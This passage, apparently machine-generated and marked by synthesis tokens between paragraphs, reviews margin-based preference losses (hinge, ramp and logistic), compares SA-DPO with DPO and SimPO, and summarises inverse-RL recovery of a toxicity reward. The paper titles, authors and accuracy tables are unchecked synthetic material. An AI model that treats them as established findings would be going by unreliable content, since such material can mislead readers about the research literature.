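Other papers use the hinge itself. *RePO* (2025) builds its loss from the rectified linear function, which has the same shape. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) replaces logistic terms with hinges in the loss for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, because the logistic terms kept producing updates for examples the model had already learned. Each answer has to reach its own threshold, so the loss does not depend on the gap between the two answers.

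A theoretical argument also supports combining a margin with the logistic loss. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair, falls steadily to 0 as the gap grows to m, and stays there. The paper proves that the ramp loss is at most 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) times the logistic loss with margin m. Training on the logistic loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the share of training pairs the model ranks wrongly, and each pair can have its own margin.

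Mohri and Zhong make the stronger claim that margins are necessary for consistency. In their proof, they consider two answers so similar that every available model gives them nearly equal scores. A model that scores everything zero then has almost the lowest possible logistic loss, yet it can rank the pair wrongly every time. A low logistic loss therefore does not guarantee a low ranking error in general. This does not contradict the log-odds formula, which applies when the difference between the two scores can take any value.

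Their remedy is to require a margin, but this doesn't help with the pair in the proof. Their bound for the modified loss includes a term for margins that the model cannot reach. If the scores can differ by at most 0.01 and the margin is 1, this term alone is at least 0.99 for the logistic loss, and the ranking error can never exceed 1, so the new guarantee is informative only where the model can separate the answers.

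Mohri and Zhong then make the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the answers. This is the principle behind the disagreement loss in maximum margin planning, and they credit structured support vector machines as an inspiration. They compared the resulting method, SA-DPO, with DPO and SimPO on Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Over five runs, the average shares of test pairs ranked correctly were:

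| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with distinct meanings | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Answers with similar meanings | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| The most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The order was the same on a second model and data set. An automated judge also preferred SA-DPO's answers to DPO's 58.5% of the time. These results support using adaptive margins to improve ranking accuracy, which rose most on the hardest pairs.

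Two of their controlled experiments are less convincing. In one, with a margin of 1, accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for a cubed hinge loss. An accuracy of 99.7% is implausibly high for predicting new human judgements, since Liu and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter reward model was right on only about 70% of held-out comparisons from the same dialogue dataset. The experiment probably measured how well each loss fits its training labels, some of which are noise.

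The other experiment used 100 pairs of answers with the same meaning, for which a calibrated model should predict a preference of about 50%. Mohri and Zhong report a final gap of about 6.3 for SA-DPO and 1.7 for DPO. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps imply preferences of 99.8% and 85%, so SA-DPO, the method with the adaptive margin, was more overconfident. Mohri and Zhong nevertheless present its lower training loss as a success.

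*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that SimPO's target margin pushes the model towards extreme probabilities, whether or not the preferred answer is factually correct, until the gap reaches the target m. But the push is still half its maximum at that point, and it never reaches zero. Conflicting labels can hold the gap at a finite value, but as the earlier table shows, that value is too large to give calibrated probabilities. Cal-DPO instead calibrates the learned reward with a separate term, which works with the hinge, squared and logistic losses.

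### Inferring the reward of an aligned language model

Preference losses can also help researchers find out what a language model has learned from RLHF. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from the models' behaviour. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired an answer from the original model with one from the trained model and treated the trained model's answer as preferred.

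They fitted rewards to these pairs with "max-margin IRL", a hinge loss with a margin of 0.8, and "max-entropy IRL", which for pairs is the logistic loss. They then added a second component to each reward, trained only on failures, meaning pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The loss for this component used a larger margin or a sharper logistic curve. One version identified failures from the score gaps alone, and another also used true toxicity labels.

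The table shows results for a model with 410 million parameters. F1 and AUC measure how well the learned reward classifies text, and higher is better. The last column is the learned reward's distance from the true reward, ignoring scale and shift, and lower is better.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Logistic | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
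| Hinge, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Logistic, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Hinge, failures from gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Logistic, failures from gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Neither basic loss is clearly better. The logistic loss has the higher F1, while the hinge loss has the higher AUC and the smaller distance from the true reward. Using failures from the gaps improves classification but moves the learned reward farther from the true one. Patel and colleagues write that this version has the lowest distance, but in their table only the versions with access to toxicity labels came closer to the true reward.

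They also prove that failures reduce ambiguity, because a larger required margin leaves fewer acceptable weights. For a linear reward, this reduction matters little, because any reward that met the old margins can be scaled up to meet the new ones without changing its rankings.

The practical results are more encouraging. On 10,000 human-labelled comments, the logistic version with failures from the gaps was right on 82.5%, compared with 77.0% for the plain logistic loss. Patel and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to retrain a model from scratch. About 6% of its output was toxic with a failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with a standard one and 4% with the true reward. But when few pairs contrasted a toxic answer with a harmless one, all the methods recovered the reward less accurately, and the failure-aware versions were sometimes worse than the standard ones.
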